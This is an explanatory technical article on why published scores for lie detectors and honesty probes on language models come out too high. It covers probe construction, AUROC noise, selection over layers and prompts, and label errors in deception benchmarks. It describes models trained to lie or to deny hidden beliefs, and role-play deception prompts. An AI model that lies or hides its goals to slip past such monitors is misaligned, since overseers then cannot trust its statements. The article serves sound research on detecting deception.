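# Optimistic bias in validating lie detectors and honesty probes for language models

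## How lie detectors for language models are built and scored

A lie detector for a language model is any method that scores whether the model's output is a lie. Some detectors read the model's text, some ask it follow-up questions and look at the pattern of replies, and some read its internal activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to each word. Developers would like to use lie detectors to audit models before release and monitor them afterwards, since a model with a hidden goal will presumably deny having one. Most of the field uses a definition borrowed from philosophy, in which a model lies when it states something it believes to be false. A model that gets a date wrong because it never learned the right one has made a mistake, which a lie detector should not flag.

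No theory predicts where in a network signs of lying will appear, so builders try many variants of a detector on a few hundred labelled examples and publish the one that scores best. If they use the same examples to choose the detector and to calculate its published score, that score will on average be higher than the detector would get on new examples. This excess is called optimistic bias.

### A linear probe, step by step

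A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of a much larger model. The most common kind is linear, meaning that it computes only a weighted sum of the activations. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) based their probes on a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had introduced a year earlier.

The researchers start from about 200 short factual statements. They give each one to the model twice, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. Both times, they insert the same statement ("The blue whale is the...") as if the model had written it. The label records which instruction preceded the statement. They also drop the last five tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so that the text breaks off before anyone could tell whether the statement is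 true. This leaves the effect of the instruction for the probe to detect. The label therefore marks an instruction to deceive, which is close to a lie but not the same thing.

As the model processes the text, every layer produces a vector of several thousand numbers for each token. Natarajan and colleagues keep only the vectors from layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The classifier takes a single vector per response, so they average the token vectors into one vector, *h*, a step known as pooling.

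Next comes the fitting. Logistic regression models the probability of deception as

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)),

and training looks for the weights *w* and the offset *b* that give deceptive examples a high *p* and honest ones a low *p*. With a few hundred examples and several thousand weights, there is almost always some *w* that separates the training examples perfectly, even if someone had assigned the labels by coin toss. Builders therefore add a penalty on large weights (regularisation), whose strength is one more thing to choose, and they pay no attention to the score on the training examples. The simpler alternative is a difference of means: average the deceptive vectors, average the honest ones, subtract, and use the resulting direction as *w*.

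The probe scores a new response by repeating the same extraction and pooling steps. The builder must also choose a threshold score above which a response counts as a lie.

### Judges and follow-up questions

A text-reading judge is a second language model that reads the transcript and estimates how likely it is that the first model lied. It needs no access to activations. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) gave GPT-5.5 Pro the model's answer and written-out reasoning, but removed the opening instructions that might have ordered the lie. The judge graded its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted a grade of 8 or more as a lie, a cut-off they chose by rule of thumb without tuning it on data.

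The follow-up method comes from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023). After a suspected lie, the researchers ask the model 48 fixed yes/no questions: 24 about lying, 10 factual, and 14 ambiguous or nonsensical. They rewind the conversation after each question so that no reply influences the next, then feed the 48 replies into a logistic regression. The method doesn't require the model to confess. In the comment *I don’t find the lie detection results that surprising*, one of the researchers tried a single question on one dataset, asking whether the previous statement was accurate. The lying model answered yes 73% of the time and the honest model 95%. A "yes" is therefore only mild evidence of honesty, but a "no" is about five times as common after a lie, and combining dozens of such questions gives stronger evidence.

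Hybrids exist too. Cooney and colleagues ask "did you lie?" and train a probe on the activations at the model's yes or no.

### Three ways to score ten answers

Suppose a detector gives these scores to five lies and five honest answers:

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Lies | 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 |
| Honest answers | 0.80, 0.55, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 |

**AUROC** is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. If a dataset has 25 possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, and the lie scores higher in 20 of them, the AUROC is 20/25 = 0.80. Random guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to score honest answers higher than lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.13 for a logistic-regression probe on a dataset in which models falsely deny knowing how to do something dangerous. Reversing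 the sign of that probe's scores would give 0.87.

**Balanced accuracy** is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, both of which depend on a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches four of the five lies and passes three of the five honest answers, so its balanced accuracy is 0.70. At 0.58, it still catches four lies but passes four honest answers, which raises the figure to 0.80. Someone who looks at the ten scores before setting the threshold can therefore gain ten percentage points without improving the detector.

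**The catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate** is the share of lies that score above a threshold that only 1% of honest answers exceed. This figure matters most to anyone who plans to run a detector on millions of mostly honest answers. With five honest answers, a 1% rate allows no false alarms, so the threshold must be above the highest honest score, 0.80, and the detector catches two of the five lies, or 40%. If the highest honest score were 0.92 instead, the AUROC would fall from 0.80 to 0.76, while the catch rate would halve to 20%. Because a single unusual answer can change the catch rate this much, a test set needs well over a hundred honest answers before the figure is reliable. Cooney and colleagues set their probe thresholds using a separate collection of ordinary assistant answers, at the score that 1% of those answers exceed.

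AUROC and balanced accuracy can differ widely. On models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie, their version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe reached an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52. The probe ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold was in the wrong place.

### How many detectors one grid contains

Every step above involves a decision, and most have several defensible options. The table shows how many combinations result from a set of options that is not large by the field's standards.

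| Choice | Options | Detectors so far |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 5 | 5 |
| Pair of training prompts | 4 | 20 |
| Training dataset | 2 | 40 |
| Tokens to pool (all, all but the last five, only the last) | 3 | 120 |
| Features (raw activations, or a sparse re-coding of them) | 2 | 240 |
| Fit (difference of means, or logistic regression at three penalties) | 4 | 960 |
| Sign of the score | 2 | 1,920 |
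| Threshold | 3 | 5,760 |

If the builder reports only AUROC, the threshold row no longer applies, but 1,920 candidates remain. Once the activations are on disk, fitting another probe takes almost no compute. Real grids can be larger. Natarajan and colleagues list 57 prompt pairs, 12 sets of facts, 5 token rules and 3 layers, which give 10,260 combinations, and they trained 2,000 probes from these.

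Researchers who copy a published method still have to make choices. Three groups re-implemented the same Goldowsky-Dill probe in 2026 and handled the tokens in three different ways. Natarajan and colleagues averaged over all tokens but the last five. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) left out the same five but made every remaining token a separate training example. Cooney and colleagues cut the last five words and trained on the five tokens just before the cut. Researchers may even choose a probe's sign empirically. According to von Klinski and colleagues, the builders of another Goldowsky-Dill probe gave it the opposite direction from the one intuition suggests because they found it worked better.

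A paper can also inherit a choice from earlier work. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) uses only layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, because an earlier paper had found the highest AUROC across datasets at that layer. The choice therefore still came from a search, and whether that matters depends on whether the two papers share test data.

### Optimistic bias as a difference of expectations

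Let *D* be the labelled data behind the reported score, and let *d* be the detector that the builder ends up with after all the trying. Write *R*(*d*, *D*) for the score that the builder reports and *T*(*d*) for the score that the same detector would get, on average, on new data from the same population. Then

optimistic bias = E[*R*(*d*, *D*)] − E[*T*(*d*)].

The expectation is taken over repeated draws of *D*. The builder repeats the whole procedure on each draw, so *d* may vary. The bias is therefore a property of the procedure, and knowing it is not enough to tell whether a particular published score is too high, because any single draw can be lucky or unlucky. If the reported scores average 0.90 and the detectors average 0.84 on new data, the bias is 0.06.

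If a builder chooses one detector before seeing *D*, its score on *D* is noisy but unbiased. When a builder scores many detectors on *D* and reports the highest score, that score is too high on average, because a detector whose score was raised by chance is more likely to be selected. The size of this bias depends on the number of detectors compared and the number of examples in *D*.

### Four reasons a good score can mislead

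The mechanism just described is selection on the scored data. The selection set is the labelled examples used to choose among candidates. A fair score has to come from a holdout, a set of examples that played no part in training or selection.

Dependence between training and test examples is harder to see, because it can remain even when the builder splits the data at random. Test sets for lie detection usually come from a small number of templates. The prompted-lying test of Cooney and colleagues has about 5,000 examples, but they were built from only 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that induce lying. A random split of those examples would put almost every prompt in both the training and test sets, so a probe could score well by recognising prompts. Cooney and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning their detectors on a separate pool of 20 prompts with separate trivia questions.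 Dependence is also a source of optimistic bias if "new data" means new prompts and situations, as it would for anyone using the detector.

Distribution shift is a different problem from an inflated score. The score is correct for the population on which the builder measured it, but the user applies the detector to another population. The same kind of probe scored 0.13 on false denials of dangerous knowledge and 0.84 on a game in which the model tries to convince a user of something untrue about itself, and neither score is inflated. Detectors often fail on new kinds of lie, and testing on held-out examples of the old kind would not reveal this failure, however carefully the builder split the data.

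All the metrics above depend on knowing which answers were lies, so wrong labels make the scores unreliable. Random labelling errors lower a good detector's score towards chance, while systematic errors can raise it. For example, if the examples labelled "deceptive" are really play-acting, a detector of play-acting will get an excellent score.

### When is an answer deceptive?

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) addresses that last worry. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, all at Google DeepMind, focus on strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. They argue that researchers do not yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, and they give three reasons.

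Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A stick insect deceives birds without intending to, and a dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without thinking about what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice is probably like the dog. To show that more than reflex is involved, researchers would have to vary the situation and test whether the behaviour depends on the model's representation of the other party's beliefs. Few datasets include such evidence.

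Researchers also use role-play, because models rarely deceive unprompted. One prompt from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret-service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its "ramrod straight" posture and steady voice, and assured the President that all was secure. MASK would count that as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was deceiving a real President. They asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use, a question they admit is leading. Most of the models rated most of the MASK prompts far less plausible than prompts from real users.

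The prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. When they wrote "Pretend you are Qwen" instead, the effect went away. If telling Gemini that it was Qwen changed its belief about itself, then "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and labeling it a lie in a dataset is incorrect.

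Smith and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently test whether detectors work on strategic deception. This is a narrower claim than saying that detectors fail on it, and it is hard to answer. The usual reply is to aim for the easier target of detecting lies, which depends only on the model's beliefs and not its intentions. Smith and colleagues grant that false statements are easier to elicit, but point out that reflexes, role-play and shifting beliefs are still problems, because the definition of lying still includes what the model believes.

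In practice, each team sets its own rule for what a model believes. von Klinski and colleagues measure lies against what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, so a model playing a flat-earther lies whenever it stays in character. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) accepts three kinds of evidence for a belief: the conversation establishes the fact, the model states it once the pressure to lie is gone, or the model's training could hardly have succeeded without the belief. Both rules are reasonable, but the same answer could be a lie under one and not the other.

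### Liars' Bench

The best-known attempt to build a broad test on the lying definition is Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. According to a *Literature Review* of their paper, it contains 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets. The responses come from four openly available models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters (Gemma 3, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3). The datasets differ in whether the model lies about the world or about itself, and in whether it lies because of an explicit instruction or a habit from training.

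A response counts as a lie if it contradicts a belief that the same model has expressed elsewhere. For the Gender Secret dataset, Kretschmar and colleagues trained models to act on a belief about the user's gender while denying that they have it. Models trained to show a behaviour so that researchers can study it are called model organisms. One of these models gives a man's daily iron requirement when asked how much iron the user needs, but denies having any information about the user's gender when asked directly. The benchmark records this denial as a lie. In the Harm-Pressure Choice dataset, a model answers a multiple-choice question about biological or cyber weapons correctly in a neutral setting but incorrectly when the user seems to have harmful plans.

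Cooney and colleagues note that under this rule, a belief counts if the model holds it in *any* context, whereas they require the model to hold it when it lies. The rule therefore does not exclude the changes in belief that concern Smith and colleagues.

Cooney and colleagues also checked some of the labels by giving the Harm-Pressure Choice examples from Llama 3.3 70B to a model without safety refusals and asking whether it agreed with the official answer to each question. It disagreed on 13% of the examples marked honest and 34% of those marked as lies. The checker also makes errors, and a wrong answer key doesn't prove that the model was sincere. But if, in the worst case, every disputed label were reversed, a perfect detector would flag only 66% of the examples marked as lies and pass 87% of those marked honest, for a balanced accuracy of 0.765. A builder who saw that score would blame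 the detector and look for a better layer, even though the labels were at fault.

Labels can be much more accurate when the material is easier. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate a label error rate of 0.74% in their 163,016 training transcripts, nearly all of which include the evidence against the false statement in the conversation itself. They checked the labels against the verdicts of another language model, Claude Fable 5, so the estimate leaves out any mistakes that the labels and Claude share.

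## Why the best of many detectors looks better than it is

Suppose a builder trains one probe at each of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B and scores them all on the same 25 lies and 25 honest answers. Suppose the probes are worthless, so each would have an AUROC of 0.5 on unlimited new data. With only 50 answers, the measured scores will scatter around 0.5. A few probes will happen to rank most of the lies above most of the honest answers, and the builder, unable to tell that this was luck, will publish the best one. Its score will be about 0.70 on average.

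That figure depends on how much a single AUROC varies by chance and how far the highest of 80 such scores tends to be above the average.

### How much one AUROC varies

An AUROC from 25 lies and 25 honest answers is an average over 625 pairs, but the pairs overlap because each answer appears in 25 of them. A single honest answer with an unusually high score can cause all 25 of its pairs to be ranked wrongly. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured AUROC and the true one, therefore depends much more on the number of answers than on the number of pairs.

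The usual formula comes from radiology, where researchers used the AUROC to judge how well a reader of scans tells diseased patients from healthy ones. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, pointed out that the AUROC is the same quantity as the Wilcoxon statistic, an older measure of whether one group's values tend to exceed another's. They could therefore borrow its standard error. If *A* is the true AUROC, *n*_L the number of lies and *n*_H the number of honest answers, then

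SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*_L − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*_H − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*_L *n*_H).

Here *Q*₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen lies both score higher than one randomly chosen honest answer, and *Q*₂ is the probability that one lie scores higher than two honest answers. The terms containing *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ account for the overlap between pairs that share an answer. If those pairs were independent, *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ would both equal *A*² and the terms would be zero. A common shortcut sets *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*), which is exact for exponential score distributions and close for many others.

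For a useless detector, *A* is 0.5, both *Q*s are 1/3, and the formula reduces to

SE = √[(*n*_L + *n*_H + 1) / (12 *n*_L *n*_H)].

With 25 of each, the standard error is √(51/7,500), or 0.082. It would be 0.02 if the 625 pairs were independent. At a true AUROC of 0.9, the full formula gives 0.046, because AUROC has less room to vary near its maximum. A 95% interval around a measured 0.90 would still run from about 0.81 to 0.99. Both formulas assume that the answers are independent, and answers from one template carry less information than the same number of independent answers.

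Noise of this size occurs in practice. An analyst took role-play dialogues released by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, split them at random into a training set and a validation set, trained a probe on the first and scored it on the second. Across several random seeds, which changed only the split, the AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.97. The validation set contained only about 17 honest dialogues. If it also contained a fifth of the deceptive ones, or about 41, the formula gives a standard error of roughly 0.03, so a range of 0.09 across a few seeds is unsurprising.

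The analyst then switched to five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, and got 0.94 on Llama 3.1 8B. Someone who had kept only the seed with the highest score could have reported 0.97 for the same method. Choosing a random seed can therefore inflate a result, although few builders would think to list the seed as a choice alongside the layer and the training data.

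### The best of eighty

The measured score of layer *j* is *R*_j = *T*_j + ε_j, where *T*_j is its true AUROC and ε_j is noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A layer with positive noise is more likely to have the highest measured score, so the selected layer's noise is above zero on average. This average is the optimistic bias defined in the previous section.

When all the *T*_j are equal, the winner is the layer with the largest ε. Let *m*_k be the average maximum of *k* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 80 draws, *m*_80 = 2.43, so the expected best score is 0.5 + 2.43 × 0.082, or 0.70. A builder who tested the winner as if it were the only layer would calculate that a useless probe scores this high less than 1% of the time.

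There is no simple exact formula for *m*_k, but there is a simple upper bound on the noise of the winner:

E[max ε_j] ≤ σ√(2 ln *k*).

The proof is short. Take any positive number *t*. Because the exponential function curves upwards, e^(*t*·E[max ε]) is at most E[e^(*t*·max ε)]. The largest of *k* positive terms is at most their sum, so this in turn is at most the sum of the *k* averages E[e^(*t*ε_j)]. For normal noise each of those averages equals e^(*t*²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* gives

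E[max ε_j] ≤ (ln *k*)/*t* + *t*σ²/2,

and the right-hand side is smallest at *t* = √(2 ln *k*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln *k*). No step requires the candidates to be independent, so the bound also covers candidates whose scores rise and fall together.

The table shows both calculations for useless detectors. The last row uses the 1,920 candidates from the previous section's grid, as if they were independent.

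| Candidates | Expected best AUROC, 25 + 25 answers | Upper bound, 25 + 25 answers | Expected best AUROC, 250 + 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 80 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 1,920 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

The bias grows fastest over the first few candidates. Going from one detector to five adds 0.10 to the bias, while going from 80 to 1,920 adds 0.08. More test data reduces the bias, but halving it takes about four times as many answers.

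The same arithmetic applies to good detectors, but the normal approximation can fail when AUROC is close to 1. If five layers all have a true AUROC of 0.90, the expected best measured score is about 0.95. For 80 such layers, the normal approximation gives an impossible 1.01, while doing the calculation on the log-odds scale, ln(*A*/(1 − *A*)), gives about 0.97. Picking the best layer can therefore easily lead papers to report AUROCs of 0.95 or more for detectors whose true AUROC is 0.90.

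Accuracy behaves in the same way. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, consider a researcher who compares 50 classifiers, each right 86% of the time, on one test set of 200 cases. If the scores are independent, the best score is expected to be 91.2%. Even a few candidates make some inflation almost certain. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, note that if *K* equally good settings each have an even chance of looking better than they are, the best of them will look better than it is with probability 1 − (1/2)^*K*. This formula also assumes independence, and it gives 97% for five settings.

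### Eighty layers are fewer than eighty tries

Layers are not independent, however. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector, so the activations at layer 40 consist largely of the activations at layer 39. Probes at the two layers will therefore give the same 50 answers similar scores. If an honest answer looks like a lie at layer 39, it will probably look like one at layer 40 too.

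To see how much this matters, split the noise into a part *c* that all the layers share and a part *u*_j that belongs to layer *j* alone. Let ρ be the correlation between the noise of any two layers. The shared part then has variance ρσ² and the separate part (1 − ρ)σ². A lucky set of test answers raises *c*, which lifts all 80 scores together, but the builder cannot gain from that by choosing one layer over another. Selection works only on the *u*_j, so the expected inflation shrinks to

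*m*_k σ√(1 − ρ).

In the running example, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the expected best score from 0.70 to 0.64, and a correlation of 0.9 lowers it to 0.56. At 0.9, the 80 layers inflate the score about as much as two or three independent layers would.

The shared luck can still make the published score too high or too low, but not too high on average.

The number of cells in a grid therefore overstates the number of independent tries, by an amount that depends on which choices the grid varies. Probes from neighbouring layers or with slightly different penalties probably behave almost like a single candidate. Probes trained on different datasets or with different instructions may have much less in common, so the best score in a grid that varies those can owe more to luck than the best score in a grid of the same size that varies only the layer.

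### When some layers really are better

So far we have assumed that all candidates are equally good, which is when the bias is largest. If one layer has a true AUROC of 0.95 and the rest are at 0.60, that layer will score highest on almost any draw of 50 answers. Noise then has little effect on which layer is selected, so the winner's reported score will, on average, be close to its true AUROC.

Most searches fall somewhere in between. Suppose the true scores of the candidates have mean μ and standard deviation τ, and that each measurement adds independent noise with standard deviation σ. A candidate with a high measured score could be good, or lucky, or some of each. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate of its true score is

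E[*T*_j | *R*_j] = μ + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (*R*_j − μ).

The fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²), called the shrinkage factor, is the share of the variation among measured scores that comes from real differences. It is also the share of the winner's lead that should remain on new data. The formula applies to the winner as it does to any other candidate, because once we know a candidate's measured score, learning that it came first tells us nothing more about its true score.

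A builder can estimate the shrinkage factor from the grid's scores. Suppose the 80 layers average 0.70 on the 25 lies and 25 honest answers, and the top layer scores 0.90. At an AUROC of 0.70 the standard error is 0.074, so σ² is about 0.0055. If the 80 measured scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, their variance is 0.01, which leaves 0.0045 for τ². The shrinkage factor is then 0.45, and the best guess for the top layer's true AUROC is 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.20, or 0.79. If the standard deviation of the 80 scores were 0.074, noise alone would explain the spread, and the best guess would be 0.70, the same as for every other layer.

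With 250 lies and 250 honest answers and the same real differences, the factor rises to 0.89 and the estimate to 0.88. Averaged over many draws, the optimistic bias in this model is

*m*_k σ²/√(τ² + σ²),

which equals the earlier *m*_k σ when τ is zero and falls as the real differences grow.

These figures are rough because probe scores tend to follow a curve over the network's depth rather than being normally distributed, and because the noise is smaller for high scores than for middling ones. If the noise has correlation ρ between layers, the builder should replace σ² with (1 − ρ)σ², since noise that all the layers share does not spread their scores apart. Otherwise the builder will shrink the winner's score too much. Even a rough estimate is better than the usual practice of reporting 0.90 without the other 79 layers' scores.

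### Screening thousands of features

If the builder keeps only the best candidate, a search over 10,000 candidates is only slightly worse than a search over 80, because the bound σ√(2 ln *k*) grows so slowly. This no longer holds when the builder keeps many winners and combines them.

This happens with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Builders like these features because people can often read a meaning into them. To make a lie detector, a builder might rank all the features by how well each separates lies from honest answers, keep the best 20, and train a classifier on those. If the builder ranks the features on all the labelled answers and then splits the data for cross-validation, the score is close to meaningless.

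If 10,000 features of pure noise are tested on the 50 answers of the running example, the best will have an AUROC of about 0.8 and the twentieth best about 0.75, counting features that separate the groups in either direction. Summing unrelated features adds up their accidental signals, while their remaining noise partly cancels. A sum of 20 such features, each with an AUROC of 0.75, has an AUROC above 0.99.

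Cross-validation can't detect the problem after the features are chosen. In each round, the classifier learns from most of the answers and is tested on the rest. But the builder picked these 20 features because they matched the labels of all 50 answers, so the accidental pattern also appears in the test answers. The bound doesn't help either, because there are more than 10^61 ways to choose 20 features from 10,000, and substituting that number for *k* gives a limit far above 1.

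Baygin and colleagues illustrate this mistake with 60 randomly labelled cases and 10,000 noise features. Screening the features on all the labels before splitting the data gives an accuracy of 93.3%, while repeating the screening within each training set gives 51.7%. They constructed the example to show the mechanism, so its figures are not measurements.

*Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) measured this bias. At the time, cancer researchers were reporting that they could distinguish tumours from healthy tissue with almost no errors, using only a handful of genes. A typical dataset had fewer than a hundred tissue samples and several thousand genes, similar in shape to a lie-detection dataset with a few hundred answers and several thousand activations.

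Ambroise and McLachlan took 62 colon samples with measurements of 2,000 genes and shuffled the labels 20 times to remove any real link between genes and labels. After each shuffle, they used a support vector machine, a kind of linear classifier, to discard the least useful genes step by step, based on all 62 samples. With 128 genes left, the cross-validated error was close to zero on average. When they repeated the gene selection within each round of cross-validation, the error rose to between 40% and 45%, about what guessing achieves on 40 tumours and 22 normal samples.

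The effect was smaller on the real labels. With another classifier, the flawed procedure found a set of three genes with an error of 6.5%, while the corrected estimate for that classifier was around 15%. The genes did carry information about the cancer, but the published error rates were less than half of what they should have been.

*A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques for classification* calls the bias well known, but cites nine publications whose results were still affected by it.

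Features from a real sparse autoencoder would probably inflate the score less than 10,000 columns of independent noise would, because many are inactive on any given 50 answers and others largely duplicate one another. But even a few hundred active features can easily produce accidental matches with 50 labels. The builder can correct for this with little extra work by redoing the ranking on each training part.

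### Tuning one or two settings

Choosing just one or two settings can make a detector look better than it is, even if its builder never screens features. Varma and Simon tested this in simulations, each using at least 1,000 datasets. Each dataset had 40 samples, half in each class, and 6,000 features unrelated to the class. For one classifier, they tuned a single number by picking the value with the lowest cross-validated error, then tested the finished classifier on 20,000 new samples.

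The true error was necessarily 50%, but the cross-validated error of the winning setting averaged 37.8%, and in more than a fifth of the datasets it was over 20 points too low. A support vector machine with two tuned parameters had a cross-validated error of 41.7%. Varma and Simon had redone the feature selection properly in every round for that classifier, so the 8.3-point gap came from the tuning alone.

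The accuracy of a coin-tossing classifier on 40 samples has a standard error of 7.9 points. A bias of 12.2 points is 1.5 standard errors, which in theory is the expected bias from choosing the best of about ten independent candidates, and 8.3 points matches the best of about four. Yet the grid for the support vector machine varied one setting by a factor of about a million and the other by a factor of about a quarter of a million. The comparison is crude, because cross-validated predictions are not independent of one another, but it suggests that a large grid of related settings can produce only as much bias as a handful of independent candidates.

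The bias was smaller on real data. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) tuned two settings of a classifier on 13 standard datasets. They tuned either once on all the data before cross-validating, or again in each round of cross-validation. Tuning once gave the lower error on all 13, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. The two largest gaps came from the breast cancer and thyroid disease datasets, which were among the smallest. Many of these biases were about as large as the differences between the rival methods that researchers use such datasets to compare.

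Cawley and Talbot's results differ from Varma and Simon's in the way the shrinkage factor would predict. Most of Cawley and Talbot's datasets had several hundred cases or more, and some settings really were better than others. A lie-detection study with 50 test answers and a large grid of settings is as noisy as Varma and Simon's simulations, even if its probes contain more signal.

Cawley and Talbot also found that a wider search can lead to a worse classifier. They compared a classifier with one shared scale for all the input features against one with a separate scale for each feature. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. But the simple version had significantly lower test error on most of the 13 datasets, and the flexible one was clearly better on only one. On a heart-disease dataset with 13 features, the flexible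 version scored better on the tuning criterion, but its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version.

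## Searches over prompts, layers and token windows in published probes

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, trained 2,000 probes to find out which choices in building a probe matter most. The paper was a February preprint, and the final version appeared at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The main numbers are the same in both versions, but the researchers describe the largest one differently in the final version.

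### Two thousand probes

The search varied four choices, and the instruction pair had the most options. Natarajan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 57 pairs. Sixteen target types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment. The deceptive half of the white-lie pair, for instance, tells the model to "tell a pleasant white lie to spare feelings". Seven pairs are controls for behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking or not knowing the answer. The remaining 34 keep the plain contrast between honesty and dishonesty and vary only the wording, from "Always tell lies" to a long paragraph about an assistant designed for deceit.

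The other choices were the set of training facts, the layer (20, 25 or 31 of Gemma 2 9B) and the token window. The five windows were the first five tokens of the response, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, and the chat template tokens alone.

Natarajan and colleagues scored these probes on 150 labelled answers, 25 honest and 25 deceptive from each of three test datasets. They then ran an analysis of variance, which splits the spread among the scores into parts that belong to each choice. If *n*_f probes share an option *f* (say, layer 25) and have a mean score of *R̄*_f, while all the probes together have a mean of *R̄*, then the share that belongs to that choice is

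Σ_f *n*_f (*R̄*_f − *R̄*)² / Σ_i (*R*_i − *R̄*)²,

where the lower sum runs over all the probes. In the ICML version they repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B and got much the same answer.

| Choice | Share of variance, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token window | 0.6% | 0.3% |
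| Everything else | 23.6% | 18.4% |

A search over instruction pairs therefore has far more room to inflate a score than a search over these token windows.

The percentages depend on what was in the grid, though. The three layers all lie in the middle and upper parts of a 42-layer network. The seven control pairs probably make poor lie detectors, which would inflate the share attributed to instructions. All the probes were also tested on the same 150 answers, so an instruction pair that happened to suit those answers would look good at every layer and with every token window. The analysis would attribute that luck to the instruction pair. Some unknown part of the 70.6% is therefore noise, and reducing it would require more test answers rather than more probes.

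### Three ways to pick a winner

Natarajan and colleagues then varied only the instruction pair and compared the resulting probes on ten datasets of between 54 and 1,136 answers.

| How they picked the probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| No search: the default Goldowsky-Dill instructions | 0.689 |
| One probe for all ten datasets, chosen on the 150 held-out answers | 0.721 |
| A separate probe for each dataset, chosen by its score on that dataset | 0.797 |

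Selection did not inflate the 0.721, because the researchers never reused the 150 held-out answers. Oddly, they list only 54 examples for AI Liar, one of the three datasets that supplied those answers. If that count includes the 50 they held out, the final test on AI Liar had two honest answers and two lies, and its AUROC could only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

The 0.797 comes from oracle selection, which means choosing the best candidate for a dataset by its score on that same dataset. Natarajan and colleagues disclose in the preprint that they ran all the probes on each dataset and reported the best one. But in the introduction they present the 0.108 difference between 0.689 and 0.797 as an improvement they achieved, under the heading that taxonomy-based prompts "substantially improve detection".

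The preprint also stresses that at least one taxonomy probe beat the default on each of the ten datasets. This is weak evidence that the taxonomy probes are better. If all 23 taxonomy probes and the default were equally good, with independent noise, at least one taxonomy probe would beat the default on a given dataset 23 times out of 24. This would happen on all ten datasets about 65% of the time.

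In the ICML abstract, Natarajan and colleagues give the universal probe's gain of 0.032 first and attribute the 0.108 to a "post-hoc oracle analysis" that reveals higher potential. This is an accurate correction, but the conclusion still presents the 0.108 as an achieved gain, and the lay summary on the conference page claims a 20% average improvement in detection accuracy. The gain was measured in AUROC, not accuracy, and the increase from 0.689 to 0.797 is only 16%. The 20% seems to be an average of ten separate percentage gains, one of which is 86%.

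The 86% relative gain comes from a part of the MASK benchmark in which the model lies about facts it knows. The default probe scored 0.374 there, worse than chance, and the best taxonomy probe scored 0.697. This dataset accounts for 0.032 of the mean gain of 0.108. At the other extreme, the gain on Convincing Game was 0.001, because the default probe already scored 0.984.

### What is in the gap of 0.076

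The oracle's lead over the universal probe is 0.797 − 0.721 = 0.076. For one dataset, let *o* be the probe that the oracle picks and *u* the universal probe, and write *R* for a measured score and *T* for a true one, as before. Then

*R*_o − *R*_u = (*R*_o − *T*_o) + (*T*_o − *T*_u) + (*T*_u − *R*_u).

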